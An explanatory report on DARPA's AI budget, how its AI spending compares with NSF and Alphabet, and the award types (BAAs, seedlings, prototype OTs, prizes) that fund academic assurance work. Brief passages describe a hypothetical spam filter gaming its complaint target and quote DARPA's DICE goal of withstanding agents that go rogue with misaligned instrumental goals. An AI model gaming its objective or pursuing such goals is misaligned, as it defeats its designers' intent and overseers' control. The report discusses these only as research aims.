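# DARPA's AI budget, funding mechanisms and grants to academic safety research

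## How DARPA is funded and how it spends

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the US military's agency for high-risk research, which will often fail but would matter a great deal if it worked. The US government set it up after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, to keep rivals from surprising the country like that again. DARPA counts stealth technology, precision weapons, the internet and automated voice recognition among its results. Its regular appropriation for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) was $4.3 billion, about half of one percent of the $839.2 billion that the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports for that year's defense appropriations act.

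DARPA has no laboratories of its own and pays universities, companies and other organizations' laboratories, which it calls performers, to do almost all of this research. The most important person to a performer is the program manager, an official on a fixed term who picks a problem, designs a research program around it and recommends whom to fund. Program managers work in six technical offices: Biological Technologies, Defense Sciences, Information Processing Techniques, Multi X, Strategic Technology and Tactical Technology. In a call for proposals from the Information Processing Techniques Office, DARPA encourages short, agile projects and refuses proposals for work that the proposer has already finished or that any government agency has already agreed to fund.

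DARPA belongs to the Department of Defense, which gained "Department of War" as a secondary name under Executive Order 14347 of September 5, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Anyone searching for documents needs both names. For example, the Pentagon's annual list of research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) lines was published as the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025) and then as the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). Appropriations acts keep the old name, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported a dispute over a proposal to rename the Pentagon when the House took up its 2027 defense bill.

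### From request to payment

In fiscal 2026, a university group studying the assurance of AI systems could have received DARPA money from a budget line called Emerging Opportunities. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*, a page in a commercial database that summarizes the Pentagon's budget books, lists AI assurance among that line's subjects.

DARPA's funding starts with a request from the administration, which in June 2025 asked Congress for $360.5 million for Emerging Opportunities. Congress then works on two separate bills. The National Defense Authorization Act sets policy and recommends amounts, but the money comes from the appropriations act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of the 2027 act, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), still appropriates sums "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated". The 2026 act became law on February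 3, 2026, with effect from the previous October 1, according to the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026). Emerging Opportunities got $345.1 million, about $15 million less than the administration had requested.

Legally, that $345.1 million is part of a single appropriation account, worth $35.0 billion in 2026, that DARPA shares with the Missile Defense Agency and many other bodies. Numbered budget lines called program elements tie the money to its purpose. In 0601122E, the code for Emerging Opportunities, 0601 stands for basic research and the final E for DARPA. Codes that start with 0602 are for applied research, and those that start with 0603 are for advanced technology development. Congress uses these lines to control spending. In the joint statement on the 2026 act, which the Senate Appropriations Committee published, Congress defined its unit of control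 as the most specific budget item in documents such as the R-1 and set a $15 million threshold for moving funds between items.

At this point the government hasn't promised money to anyone outside it. It makes that commitment, called an obligation, when DARPA signs or extends an award, which can take various legal forms. The university does the work and bills for it, and the payments follow over months or years. Research appropriations stay open for new obligations for two fiscal years, so DARPA may obligate 2026 money in 2027 and pay it out in 2028. Some of the Emerging Opportunities budget line never reaches performers, because it includes a support project that pays for networks, security, contractor services and program management.

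The gap between appropriation and obligation can be wide. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complains that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the defense money in Public Law 119-21, a special budget law of 2025, almost a year after Congress passed it. People use four different numbers in statements like "DARPA spent X on Y in 2026."

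### How large the budget is

The Pentagon sorts research by how close it is to use. In basic research, researchers look for new knowledge about how something works, with no particular product in mind. In applied research, they study whether such knowledge can meet a specific military need. In advanced technology development, they build components and prototypes and test them in the field or in a realistic simulation. A mathematical study of when neural networks make confident mistakes would be basic research. Turning the result into a warning system for a drone's camera would be applied research, and flying the drone with that system would be advanced technology development.

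DARPA's totals, from the April 2026 edition of the R-1, look like this in millions of dollars:

| Category | 2025 actual | 2026 regular appropriation | 2026 extra (Public Law 119-21) | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 366.2 | 345.1 | 12.5 | 387.6 |
| Applied research | 1,519.8 | 1,738.1 | 344.5 | 2,098.8 |
| Advanced technology development | 2,254.3 | 2,109.0 | 110.0 | 2,439.5 |
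| Management support | 268.7 | 129.3 | 0 | 113.5 |
| Total | 4,409.0 | 4,321.5 | 467.0 | 5,039.4 |

Even the "actual" column is not cash paid out. The exhibit measures authority to enter into obligations.

DARPA's 2027 request of $5.039 billion is about 5% more than its 2026 total of $4.789 billion, which includes the $4.322 billion regular appropriation that Congress enacted and $467 million from Public Law 119-21. DARPA's website compares the request with the regular appropriation, which makes the increase about 17%.

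DARPA's 2026 money is of two kinds. Regular appropriations are discretionary money, which Congress votes on every year in appropriations acts. Public Law 119-21 provided mandatory money, meaning budget authority from a law other than an appropriations act. It passed through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, and included about $152 billion for national defense. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress wrote this money for broad purposes and specific weapons and left out the usual statement tying each provision to a budget line. The R-1 therefore labels the column for this money a "spend plan". The Pentagon decided DARPA's share, $467 million, and more than half of it, $250 million, goes to a single line for manufacturing, maintenance and supply chains.

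The 17% increase is the fair measure of growth in DARPA's yearly budget, because the entire $5.039 billion request is discretionary and a one-time infusion is a poor guide to the next year's funding. But 5% is closer to how much more research DARPA could buy in 2027 than in 2026.

The R-1 has a separate fund for Golden Dome, the administration's missile defense project, which includes a line under DARPA's name with $697.7 million in 2026 and a request for $174.3 million in 2027. DARPA's total excludes this line. If it were included, the agency's funding would fall by about 5%, from $5.49 billion to $5.21 billion, instead of rising. Leaving it out seems reasonable, because the line carries the code of the Secretary of Defense's office and missile defense has little to do with university work on AI.

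DARPA's 2027 request includes $388 million for basic research, the category closest to ordinary university science. That is just under 8% of the request, but it is growing, while basic research funding in the rest of the Pentagon is not. The department-wide request for basic research is about 9% below the regular 2026 appropriation. If Congress approved it in full, DARPA would hold 18% of the department's basic research money.

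### What Congress has done with the 2027 request

Congress has not agreed to it, or to anything else for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee approved its defense bill 34 to 27, on party lines, and reported it on June 26, 2026. The House passed its version of the authorization act on July 22. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last five of its spending bills on November 16, six weeks into the fiscal year. It recommended $1,072.7 billion for defense, almost exactly the amount requested. A matching total does not mean every line will be funded as requested. In 2026 the defense act's total was $8.4 billion above the request, but Emerging Opportunities still lost its $15 million.

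In the meantime the government runs on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies going at existing funding levels. The House passed the current one at the start of September (Heckman, 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*), and it expires on December 11. Another looks likely. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, expects a stopgap "until sometime in February or March" (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first procedural step toward a single package combining a stopgap with the defense authorization act (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

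DARPA's $5.039 billion is therefore still only a request. The agency is operating at roughly its regular 2026 funding rate, and a continuing resolution does not extend funding of the kind Public Law 119-21 provided. Such delays are no longer unusual. The military operated under a continuing resolution for all of fiscal 2025, and the 2026 act came four months late.

### The new budget lines of 2026

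DARPA's AI spending is hard to trace from 2025 to 2026 because the agency changed its research budget lines. In the 2026 budget, it replaced all thirteen existing lines, most of them named after technologies, with eight new ones, several of them named after purposes.

| Category | Lines up to 2025 | Lines from 2026, with the 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | Defense Research Sciences; Basic Operational Medical Research Science | Emerging Opportunities ($387.6 million) |
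| Applied research | Biomedical Technology; Information and Communications Technology; Tactical Technology; Materials and Biological Technology; Electronics Technology | Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics ($1,624.5 million); Warfighting Performance ($364.1 million); Access and Awareness ($110.1 million); Effects (nothing in 2027) |
| Advanced technology development | Network-Centric Warfare Technology; Command, Control and Communications Systems; Sensor Technology; Advanced Aerospace Systems; Space Programs and Technology; Advanced Electronics Technologies | DARPA Advanced Technology Development ($1,568.1 million); Advanced Complex Systems ($540.4 million); Advanced Enabling Technologies ($331.0 million) |

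The old budget lines do not match the new ones one for one. HigherGov's *Electronics Technology* shows many of that line's efforts moving to the lines for manufacturing, maintenance and supply chains, while part of Tactical Technology went to Access and Awareness. In advanced technology development, Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) finds that projects made up of former Network-Centric Warfare work account for most of the new line named after DARPA. The largest of those projects, at $974 million in the 2026 request, has the same name as its line, which Forecast International fairly calls confusing.

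The Information and Communications Technology budget line, which covered DARPA's work on computing systems, was worth $353 million in 2025. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology* lists a request of zero for 2026. The zero is misleading because it reflects a dropped budget heading rather than an end to DARPA's computing work. AI now appears under Emerging Opportunities, whose largest project is mathematics and computer science, and under Advanced Enabling Technologies, which according to HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* combines AI and software with electronics, photonics, materials and quantum science.

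No DARPA budget line, old or new, has AI in its name. The Army had three such lines in 2026, worth $68 million together. To find DARPA's AI total, someone has to go through the projects within each line and add up the AI spending, and the result depends on what they count as AI.

### Assurance, robustness and alignment

DARPA mostly uses two other words for the AI safety research it funds, and the difference in wording matters when reading its awards.

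Assurance is evidence that a system will behave as required under stated conditions. For example, an elevator inspector loads the car with weights, tests the brakes and certifies it for eight people. The certificate is good evidence that the elevator can safely carry eight people, but not that it can carry sixteen.

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual or someone manipulates them. A robust spam filter, for example, still catches a scam after the sender replaces some letters with digits.

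Alignment means that a system pursues what its designers intend. A system can have robustness and assurance without it, so an award for robustness doesn't necessarily fund work on alignment. Suppose a company trains its spam filter to reduce complaints about spam, and the filter ends up deleting every message from a stranger. Complaints drop to zero. The filter is robust because no spammer can get past it, and tests provide assurance that it meets the requirement as written, which is to keep complaints below a target. But the company wanted its staff to receive their mail. Assurance could cover alignment as well, but the requirement would have to describe what the designers really want, and someone would have to know how to collect the evidence, both of which are hard.

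Since an executive order of September 29, 2026, federal pages have been using "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence. In writing on AI safety, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, but on a federal page from the last two months it may mean something as ordinary as software that sorts images. A search for "artificial intelligence" alone can miss such pages.

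## How much DARPA spends on AI, compared with NSF and industry

DARPA spends about $320 million a year on research whose main subject is AI, roughly 7% of its budget. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's general funder of university science, spends about $550 million. Most of the much larger figures cited for DARPA are correct but measure other things, such as how many of its programs use AI somewhere or how much it has promised to spend over several years.

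Suppose DARPA runs a four-year, $40 million program to build a robot submarine, and $4 million of that pays for the software that steers it. A count of spending on AI research might include the $4 million, or it might leave the program out because its main subject is submarines. A count of programs that use AI would include it as one program. A press release about a big AI campaign could include the full $40 million.

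### Research about AI

Federal agencies report their computing research to the White House every year under twelve headings, including AI. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026).

| Agency and heading | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
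| DARPA, AI | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| NSF, AI | 550.0 | 549.4 | 412.0 |
| Rest of the Pentagon, AI | 359.4 | 429.9 | 340.3 |
| NSF, AI-related work under other headings | 274.9 | 340.7 | 104.7 |
| DARPA, electronics | 677.2 | 730.8 | 1,001.2 |
| DARPA, cybersecurity and privacy | 185.4 | 261.9 | 195.6 |

DARPA's $323.9 million for AI research in 2025 is 7.3% of the $4,409.0 million that the Department of War lists for the agency that year. NSF spends about $1.70 on AI research for every dollar DARPA spends, and the ratio is nearly the same in all three years. DARPA accounts for less than half of the Pentagon's AI research under this heading, and about 14% of the federal total of $2,357.4 million.

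The AI heading covers work on making AI systems easier to interpret and control and harder to attack, so DARPA's research on assurance and robustness could fall under it. The council doesn't divide the heading any further, so the table doesn't show total spending on safety.

The 2026 column lists what the administration requested for AI, including $241.8 million for DARPA. The drop of a quarter it shows for both DARPA and NSF is therefore only a proposal. The National Science and Technology Council published the column in May 2026, three months after the 2026 defense act became law, but still used the request from a year earlier. The council warns that final spending may differ and that agencies tend to end up above the request in high-priority areas. The 2024 and 2025 columns are more reliable because they rest on money that Congress provided, though they too measure authority to spend rather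 than payments.

### What the count leaves out

Agencies report each program in full under the heading that fits its main subject. If DARPA designs a chip for running neural networks, the agency can report all of the money under electronics rather than AI.

The council tries to catch such cases in a separate table of AI-related work under other headings. NSF reports $340.7 million there for 2025, which raises its total to $890.1 million. DARPA has no row in that table. The ratio of DARPA's total to NSF's is then about 1 to 2.7, which makes NSF's lead look much bigger.

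That ratio compares a wide count with a narrow one. A missing row doesn't mean that DARPA reported zero AI spending, and at least some of its $730.8 million for electronics or $261.9 million for cybersecurity very likely involves AI. Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, described efforts that advance AI and cyber capabilities together in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank.

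NSF's figures allow a guess at the missing row. Nearly all of its 2025 entries are round percentages of the headings they come from: 10% of electronics research, 20% of networks, 30% of data management and 40% of cybersecurity. NSF probably applied a flat percentage to each heading instead of reviewing its awards one by one. Applying the same percentages to DARPA's headings gives about $188 million, most of it from cybersecurity ($105 million) and electronics ($73 million). DARPA's AI total would then be about $512 million, close to 12% of its budget, and the ratio to NSF would be back at 1 to 1.7.

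This is a rough guess, because DARPA's electronics research may contain far more or far less AI than NSF's. But NSF's apparent lead grows from 1.7 to 2.7 only because one agency filled in a table row that the other left blank.

A bigger gap is that DARPA's headings in the supplement add up to only $1,363.0 million for 2025, or 31% of its budget. The supplement doesn't cover the rest, so AI spending within an aircraft or medical program may not appear under any heading. DARPA also reports nothing under robotics and autonomous systems in any of the three years, which is odd given how much its officials talk about autonomy.

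Adding up the AI projects in DARPA's justification books, the volumes in which it explains its request to Congress, doesn't give a useful total either, because the sums are for broad projects. Forecast International, drawing on the 2026 book, lists $445.3 million for a project called Advanced Systems, which has no AI label. The $360.5 million request for the Emerging Opportunities line is more relevant to AI. According to HigherGov's summary, the line's largest project includes AI assurance, AI-driven mathematics and scalable AI reasoning, but also quantum technologies and the translation of old code into safer programming languages. Other projects in the line cover microelectronics, materials and safe anesthesia in the field. Counting the whole request as AI would overstate the spending, but leaving it out would omit some of the research that matters most here.

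### NSF's own total, and what reaches universities

*Super Intelligence*, NSF's web page on what it used to call AI, cites investments of "over $700 million each year". That is more than the $549.4 million under the AI heading and less than the $890.1 million with related work added. The page doesn't break down the sum or tie it to a particular year, so the figures can't be reconciled exactly. But NSF's description is broad enough to include the use of AI for discovery in every field of science and the study of AI's economic and social effects, so a biologist's AI-assisted project might well count toward the $700 million and not under the AI heading.

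The phrase "each year" may also be out of date, since the 2026 proposal includes only $516.7 million for NSF's AI research and its AI-related work under other headings combined.

DARPA is a smaller source of AI funding for university researchers than any of these ratios suggest. Its director, Stephen Winchell, said in May 2026 that the agency's money goes in roughly equal thirds to academia, to small businesses and non-traditional contractors, and to larger organizations that do systems engineering and classified work (Zoldi, 2026, *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?*). If AI research follows the same split, universities got about $108 million of DARPA's AI money in 2025. NSF gives most of its money to universities, so it probably gives them four or five times as much AI funding as DARPA does.

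DARPA and NSF also fund research differently. Turek told CSIS that DARPA was unlikely to behave like NSF and simply seed a field with money. DARPA starts from a gap in what the military can do or understand, builds a program around particular problems and pays people to work on them. A university group could do better at DARPA than the totals suggest if its question fits a current program, but otherwise NSF is the more natural place to apply.

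### Programs that use AI

When DARPA officials talk about AI, they often count programs instead of dollars. In September 2018, DARPA (2018) said that more than 20 of its programs were advancing the state of the art in AI and more than 60 were applying AI. The applications ranged from software agents that share radio spectrum to tools that find and patch security holes. Steven Walker, the director at the time, put the total at 80 of 250 programs, or 32%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

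By March 2024 the share had more than doubled, at least on paper. Turek's estimate was "something like 70 percent" of programs.

Some of that growth must be real, since machine learning spread across technical fields in those years. But Turek was counting programs with "some type of AI, machine learning, autonomy", which may be broader than Walker's "AI-related", and he offered the number as a guess in conversation. In the same answer, he said AI's spread made it hard to summarize the agency's work as a whole.

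Multiplying 70% by DARPA's budget overstates its AI spending, at $3 billion a year, because a program to develop artificial blood counts in full if someone on the team uses machine learning to sort through molecules. In 2018, only about 8% of DARPA's programs were trying to improve AI itself, and another 24% were using it for something else. The 8% is far below 70% and close to AI's 7% share of the budget in 2025, though the similarity may be a coincidence, since one is a share of programs and the other a share of money seven years later.

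### The AI Next pledge

The best-known figure for DARPA's AI spending, $2 billion, dates from September 7, 2018, when Walker announced a campaign called AI Next at a symposium for the agency's 60th anniversary. DARPA's press release promised "more than $2 billion" over multiple years, but Walker called the campaign a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan" in his speech, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

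The pledge averages around $400 million a year over five years, but it includes work DARPA was already paying for. According to the release, the investment would go to "new and existing programs", and Walker said the plan comprised all of DARPA's AI investments. Without a figure for what the agency would have spent anyway, there is no way to tell how much the campaign added.

It is also unclear how many programs the $2 billion paid for. DARPA's *AI Next*, a later page on the campaign, describes a portfolio of "some 50 new and existing programs". Winchell put the number at 130 in his 2026 speech, and according to Zoldi the $2 billion "launched" them. The average would be $40 million per program if there were 50, or about $15 million if there were 130. The higher count may include small studies, or programs that began after DARPA wrote the page.

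AI Next matters for safety research because its five technical themes included "robust AI" and "adversarial AI" from the start. Walker also wanted DARPA to analyze the inner workings of AI systems, partly to guarantee their performance in military and safety-critical uses. DARPA did not say in the announcement how it would divide the money among the themes.

Winchell's claim that the campaign laid the groundwork for today's commercial and military AI deserves some skepticism. DARPA described AI Next in 2018 as a push beyond "second-wave" machine learning, its term for systems that find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. The commercial models that followed came largely from applying second-wave methods on a vastly larger scale. Some AI Next research surely contributed to them, but the campaign mainly aimed to develop other methods.

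The federal government can pledge a large sum for AI while funding for science as a whole falls. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports both the new pledge and a statement by the White House's senior science adviser that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

### DARPA and industry

Company accounts include two figures that can be compared with DARPA's AI figure. Research and development expense is the year's cost of developing new technology and products, much of it salaries and computing. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lasting assets, which at a large AI company are mostly servers and data centers. For 2024, the latest year for which DARPA's AI figure is an actual amount, the annual report of Google's parent, Alphabet, lists $49.3 billion of research and development expense and $52.5 billion of capital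 expenditure, and both have grown since.

It is fairest to compare DARPA's research spending with companies' research spending. Alphabet's data centers mostly run search, video and cloud services for customers, and DARPA has no equivalent. Adding data center spending to research expense would also count some machines twice, because research expense already includes depreciation on research servers.

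On that basis, DARPA's AI research in 2024 came to $322.3 million, about 0.7% of what Alphabet spent on research. This exaggerates the gap somewhat, since Alphabet's figure also covers phones, maps and self-driving cars, and the company doesn't report AI separately. But if only a tenth of it were comparable, Alphabet, which is one company among several, would still spend 15 times as much as DARPA.

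There is a strong case that DARPA's money is now marginal. If the agency doubled its AI research, the field as a whole would barely change. DARPA can't train models on the scale of the leading companies, and it can't expect to steer those companies with grants that are tiny compared with their budgets.

DARPA's leaders mostly accept this and say they fund what companies neglect. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Walker said in 2018 that the agency would take on technical problems that companies avoid because they are too risky or offer too little short-term profit. Winchell said in 2026 that DARPA isn't trying to compete with the companies that build frontier models. He listed work at the edges of commercial AI, such as thousandfold gains in speed, large cuts in power use, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to verify how a model behaves. DARPA's *AI Forge* makes a similar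 argument about research that companies and universities would each struggle to do alone.

Agency heads can be expected to say that their agency does work nobody else will, so the claim needs checking against examples. Turek's main example at CSIS was a program on defending AI systems against deception, such as a sticker that makes a vision system mistake a tank for a school bus. Some of the new defenses came from work with researchers at Google, so industry was also working on the problem. But an advertising company has little reason to focus on military uses, and DARPA gave the resulting tools to the Pentagon's AI office and released them to the public as open-source software.

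DARPA's argument is most convincing where the customer is the military, or where the result is a public tool that no single company would profit from. It is weaker for the reliability of commercial chatbots and coding agents, because their makers lose business when those products fail. The 150-to-1 ratio with Alphabet doesn't show how much DARPA matters to safety research. That would require comparing what DARPA and the companies each spend on assurance and robustness, and neither the federal supplement nor Alphabet's accounts list that spending separately.

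## The kinds of award DARPA uses for AI research

A university seeking DARPA funding answers a call for proposals and, if it wins, signs a legal agreement called an instrument. People often confuse the call with the agreement. A broad agency announcement (BAA), for example, is a call that states a research problem and invites differing proposals to solve it. The agreement that follows can take any of four main forms.

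| Instrument | What it does | Rules for the university | Ninth character of the award number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement contract | Buys research for the government's own use | Federal procurement regulations | C |
| Grant | Supports research with little agency involvement | Federal grant rules | 1 |
| Cooperative agreement | Supports research in which the agency stays substantially involved | Federal grant rules | 2 |
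| Other transaction (OT) | Pays for research or a prototype on largely negotiable terms | Mostly what the two sides agree | 9 |

Researchers often call any award a grant, so the award number is useful for identifying its type. *Choir* (2026), a paper on AI agents that translate mathematics into a form computers can check, acknowledges DARPA agreement HR0011262E027. HR0011 is DARPA's contracting office, 26 is the fiscal year, and the 2 after 26 means a cooperative agreement. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) acknowledges HR001125C0304, a procurement contract, along with money from Apple and a Navy grant. Both are academic AI papers, so readers can't reliably infer the type of award from a paper's subject.

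DARPA reserves the right in its *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) to choose the award instrument, regardless of which one the proposer requested. A university seeking a procurement contract needs a basic cybersecurity certificate before it applies. A university requesting a grant must supply a one-page public summary, which DARPA posts online if it funds the proposal.

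For most academics, the right to publish probably matters more than the type of award. Pentagon policy is to restrict "fundamental research" as little as possible. The term covers basic and applied research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. Awards for other work can require researchers to ask DARPA's permission before publishing. Proposers say whether they think their work is fundamental, but DARPA decides. For fundamental research funded through grants, cooperative agreements or OTs, DARPA also checks senior staff for foreign influence, separately from the scientific review.

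### Broad agency announcements

The Information Processing Techniques Office keeps one BAA open all year for ideas that don't fit a current program. It accepts abstracts from June 22, 2026 to June 22, 2027, and only people whose abstracts it judges favorably may submit a full proposal. Reviewers can reject an abstract as generic or boilerplate without fully evaluating it. DARPA strongly encourages researchers to contact a program manager before writing anything. Even a strong idea is unlikely to get far unless a program manager is interested in it.

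This call is unusually direct about AI safety. One of the office's aims is to "mitigate risks of misalignment of machine actions and human interests", which is close to how alignment researchers describe their work. The call doesn't set aside any money for that aim.

A program BAA is narrower and faster. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) seeks ways for many AI agents, built by different companies, to coordinate without a central controller. DARPA held an information day on May 29 and posted the call on June 10. Abstracts, which it encouraged but did not require, were due 20 days after the posting, on June 30, and full proposals were due 76 days after it, on August 25.

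DICE splits the work into coordination among agents, control of each agent while it runs, and testing in simulation. The control work overlaps with safety research. DARPA wants the group to withstand agents "going rogue by developing instrumental goals misaligned with mission" (an instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with another goal). But DICE's purpose is to help autonomous forces act faster than an enemy, which some safety researchers would not want to work on.

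DICE allows procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and two kinds of other transaction (OT), but no grants. In the federal grants listing, DARPA did not specify the number or size of awards.

The Defense Sciences Office still uses a BAA for its standing call, DARPA's *Defense Sciences Office (DSO) Office-wide BAA* (2026), but some other offices do not. DARPA's *Strategic Technology Office-wide Announcement* (2025) and *Multi X Office (MXO) Office-wide Innovative Solutions Opening* (2026) are a newer kind of open call, based on the laws governing OTs and related agreements, so someone who searches only for BAAs will miss them.

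### Seedlings

A seedling is a small early study that tests whether an idea could support a full program. The word describes the purpose of the money rather than a separate kind of call or instrument, and a program manager can fund a seedling through an office-wide BAA.

Suppose a program manager thinks mathematical proofs could show that a drone's vision system will never mistake a hospital for a barracks, but nobody knows whether such proofs work on large neural networks. The manager could pay one university group to try the method for six months, and DARPA would lose little if it failed. If it works, the manager can present the result to DARPA's leadership as evidence for a full program. If they approve the program, DARPA publishes a call and other teams can compete.

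The university that did the seedling must then usually compete for a larger award too. It has an advantage because it already has results and the program manager knows its work. Seedlings are also hard for outsiders to trace, because a small award under a general call may have no program name.

### AI Exploration

In 2018 DARPA turned this kind of early test into a regular public competition for AI. Its *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018) was an umbrella call under which the agency posted individual topics as they came up. Each topic stayed open for at least 30 days, and DARPA aimed to make awards within 90 days of posting it. Peter Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director, said the intent was "to get researchers on contract quickly", according to ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site.

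Each award was an OT for a prototype, worth up to $1 million including any money the performer contributed. It began with a feasibility study of three to nine months, and DARPA could then pay for a proof of concept lasting another nine to 15 months. The two together were not supposed to exceed 18 months.

AI Exploration seems to have lapsed. SamSearch's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2024), a page in a commercial database, shows an umbrella call that opened on December 5, 2024 and closed on December 4, 2025. DARPA doesn't appear to have published another, though projects from that last round may still be running.

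The last edition kept the 90-day limit. According to the text reproduced by OrangeSlices AI, a contracting news site, DARPA could withdraw if the two sides hadn't signed in time. This is a risk for universities, whose lawyers can spend months on publication and intellectual property terms. In a request for information on its AI Forge program, DARPA asked universities whether they had managed to sign a subcontract within 30 days and, if not, what had delayed them.

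### Disruptioneering and CLARA

The Defense Sciences Office has a similar fast route called Disruptioneering, which isn't limited to AI. Under DARPA's *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025), each topic stayed open for at most 60 days, and DARPA aimed to sign awards within 120 days of posting the topic. The announcement itself closed on September 29, 2026.

One of its topics was CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), which is about assurance. Machine learning works on many problems but gives weak evidence that any particular answer is right. Automated reasoning, in which a computer applies explicit logical rules, can prove its answers but works on far fewer problems. According to DARPA's *CLARA*, companies usually add some reasoning to the outside of a language model. DARPA wants machine learning and automated reasoning combined throughout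 the system.

*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, a briefing by the program manager (Grosof, 2026), gives the example of a targeting system that must not fire too close to a school bus. A neural network might recognize the vehicles while logical rules decide whether a strike is allowed, and the system would produce a proof of its conclusion that an engineer could check line by line. Under CLARA's targets, every system must be fully verifiable and have an error rate no higher than that of the best existing method.

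A valid proof can still reach a false conclusion if its inputs are wrong. If the neural network mistakes the bus for a truck, the system can prove that the strike is allowed and still be wrong. In DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), a prospective applicant pointed out that guarantees depend on the learning system giving accurate probabilities. DARPA replied that CLARA systems should report how reliable their probabilities are, for example as a range. That would help, but someone still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable before firing.

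CLARA pays up to $2 million per project, twice the 2018 limit for AI Exploration. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes a first phase of 15 months and an optional second phase of nine. The $2 million has to cover computing and includes up to $60,000 for winning two hackathons, in which teams combine their tools to solve a test problem. Only the top team in each hackathon gets paid, but DARPA told all applicants to budget as if they would win both. DARPA also expects performers to release their software as open source.

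Applying took fairly little work at first. The optional abstract had one page of technical content and answered three of the eight questions in the Heilmeier Catechism, a list named after a 1970s DARPA director that starts with what the researcher is trying to do. DARPA posted the call on February 10, 2026, with full proposals due around April 10. DARPA (2026) then extended the deadline to April 17 and the target date for awards to June 16, which is 126 days after posting and six days over the 120-day limit.

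The work was due to start on June 22, but DARPA doesn't appear to have named any of the winners, and it didn't say in advance how many there would be. CLARA is therefore good evidence that DARPA wants to fund assurance, but it doesn't yet show which universities, if any, received money for it.

### The legal conditions for a prototype OT

AI Exploration and Disruptioneering both rely on OTs for prototypes, which DARPA can't use for just anything. The relevant law is section 4022 of title 10 of the US Code, or section 2371b in older documents. The project has to be directly relevant to making military personnel and their equipment more effective, or to improving equipment that the military uses or plans to acquire. As DARPA's Disruptioneering announcement restates the law, at least one of these conditions must also hold:

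- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution participates to a significant extent.
- All significant participants outside the federal government are small businesses, nontraditional defense contractors or nonprofit research institutions.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive states in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

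A nontraditional defense contractor is, roughly, one that has gone at least a year without a defense contract under the government's full cost accounting standards. A large arms manufacturer usually doesn't qualify, so it has to bring in a suitable partner or pay a third of the cost.

Nonprofit universities count as nonprofit research institutions, so those that do a significant part of the work meet the first condition and don't have to share the cost. This also makes them attractive partners for large contractors.

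DARPA counts a proof of concept as a prototype, so it can use prototype OTs to fund basic research. CLARA's awards are prototype OTs, for example, even though Grosof's briefing labels the program as basic research. DARPA's definition seems generous, but it gives theorists access to a fast type of award that Congress created with equipment in mind.

The bigger risk for a university is that, under Disruptioneering, DARPA pays a fixed sum only when the performer completes each agreed milestone. CLARA has eight quarterly periods, so a full $1.94 million award, excluding hackathon prizes, averages about $240,000 per quarter. If a result takes six months longer than planned, the university may have to keep paying its researchers while it waits for DARPA's money. In exchange, the university avoids most procurement paperwork and generally keeps its intellectual property, while the government gets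 a license.

### Prize challenges

A prize challenge pays for results, so competitors take on even more of the risk. DARPA's main recent AI prize challenge is the AI Cyber Challenge, which it announced in August 2023 and ran with ARPA-H, the government's health research agency. Teams built systems that used AI to find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help.

DARPA first gave seven small businesses $1 million each to develop their entries. After a semifinal in August 2024, seven teams won $2 million each and went on to the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025. Team Atlanta came first and won $4 million. Two security companies, Trail of Bits and Theori, won $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA awarded $29.5 million across all three stages. In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found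 18 real flaws.

Universities did well. Team Atlanta combined Georgia Tech, the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, and Samsung's research arm. Another finalist, Shellphish, included researchers from Arizona State, Purdue and the University of California, Santa Barbara. But a university without a small-business partner had to find money for its entry before winning any, which favors groups that already have funding.

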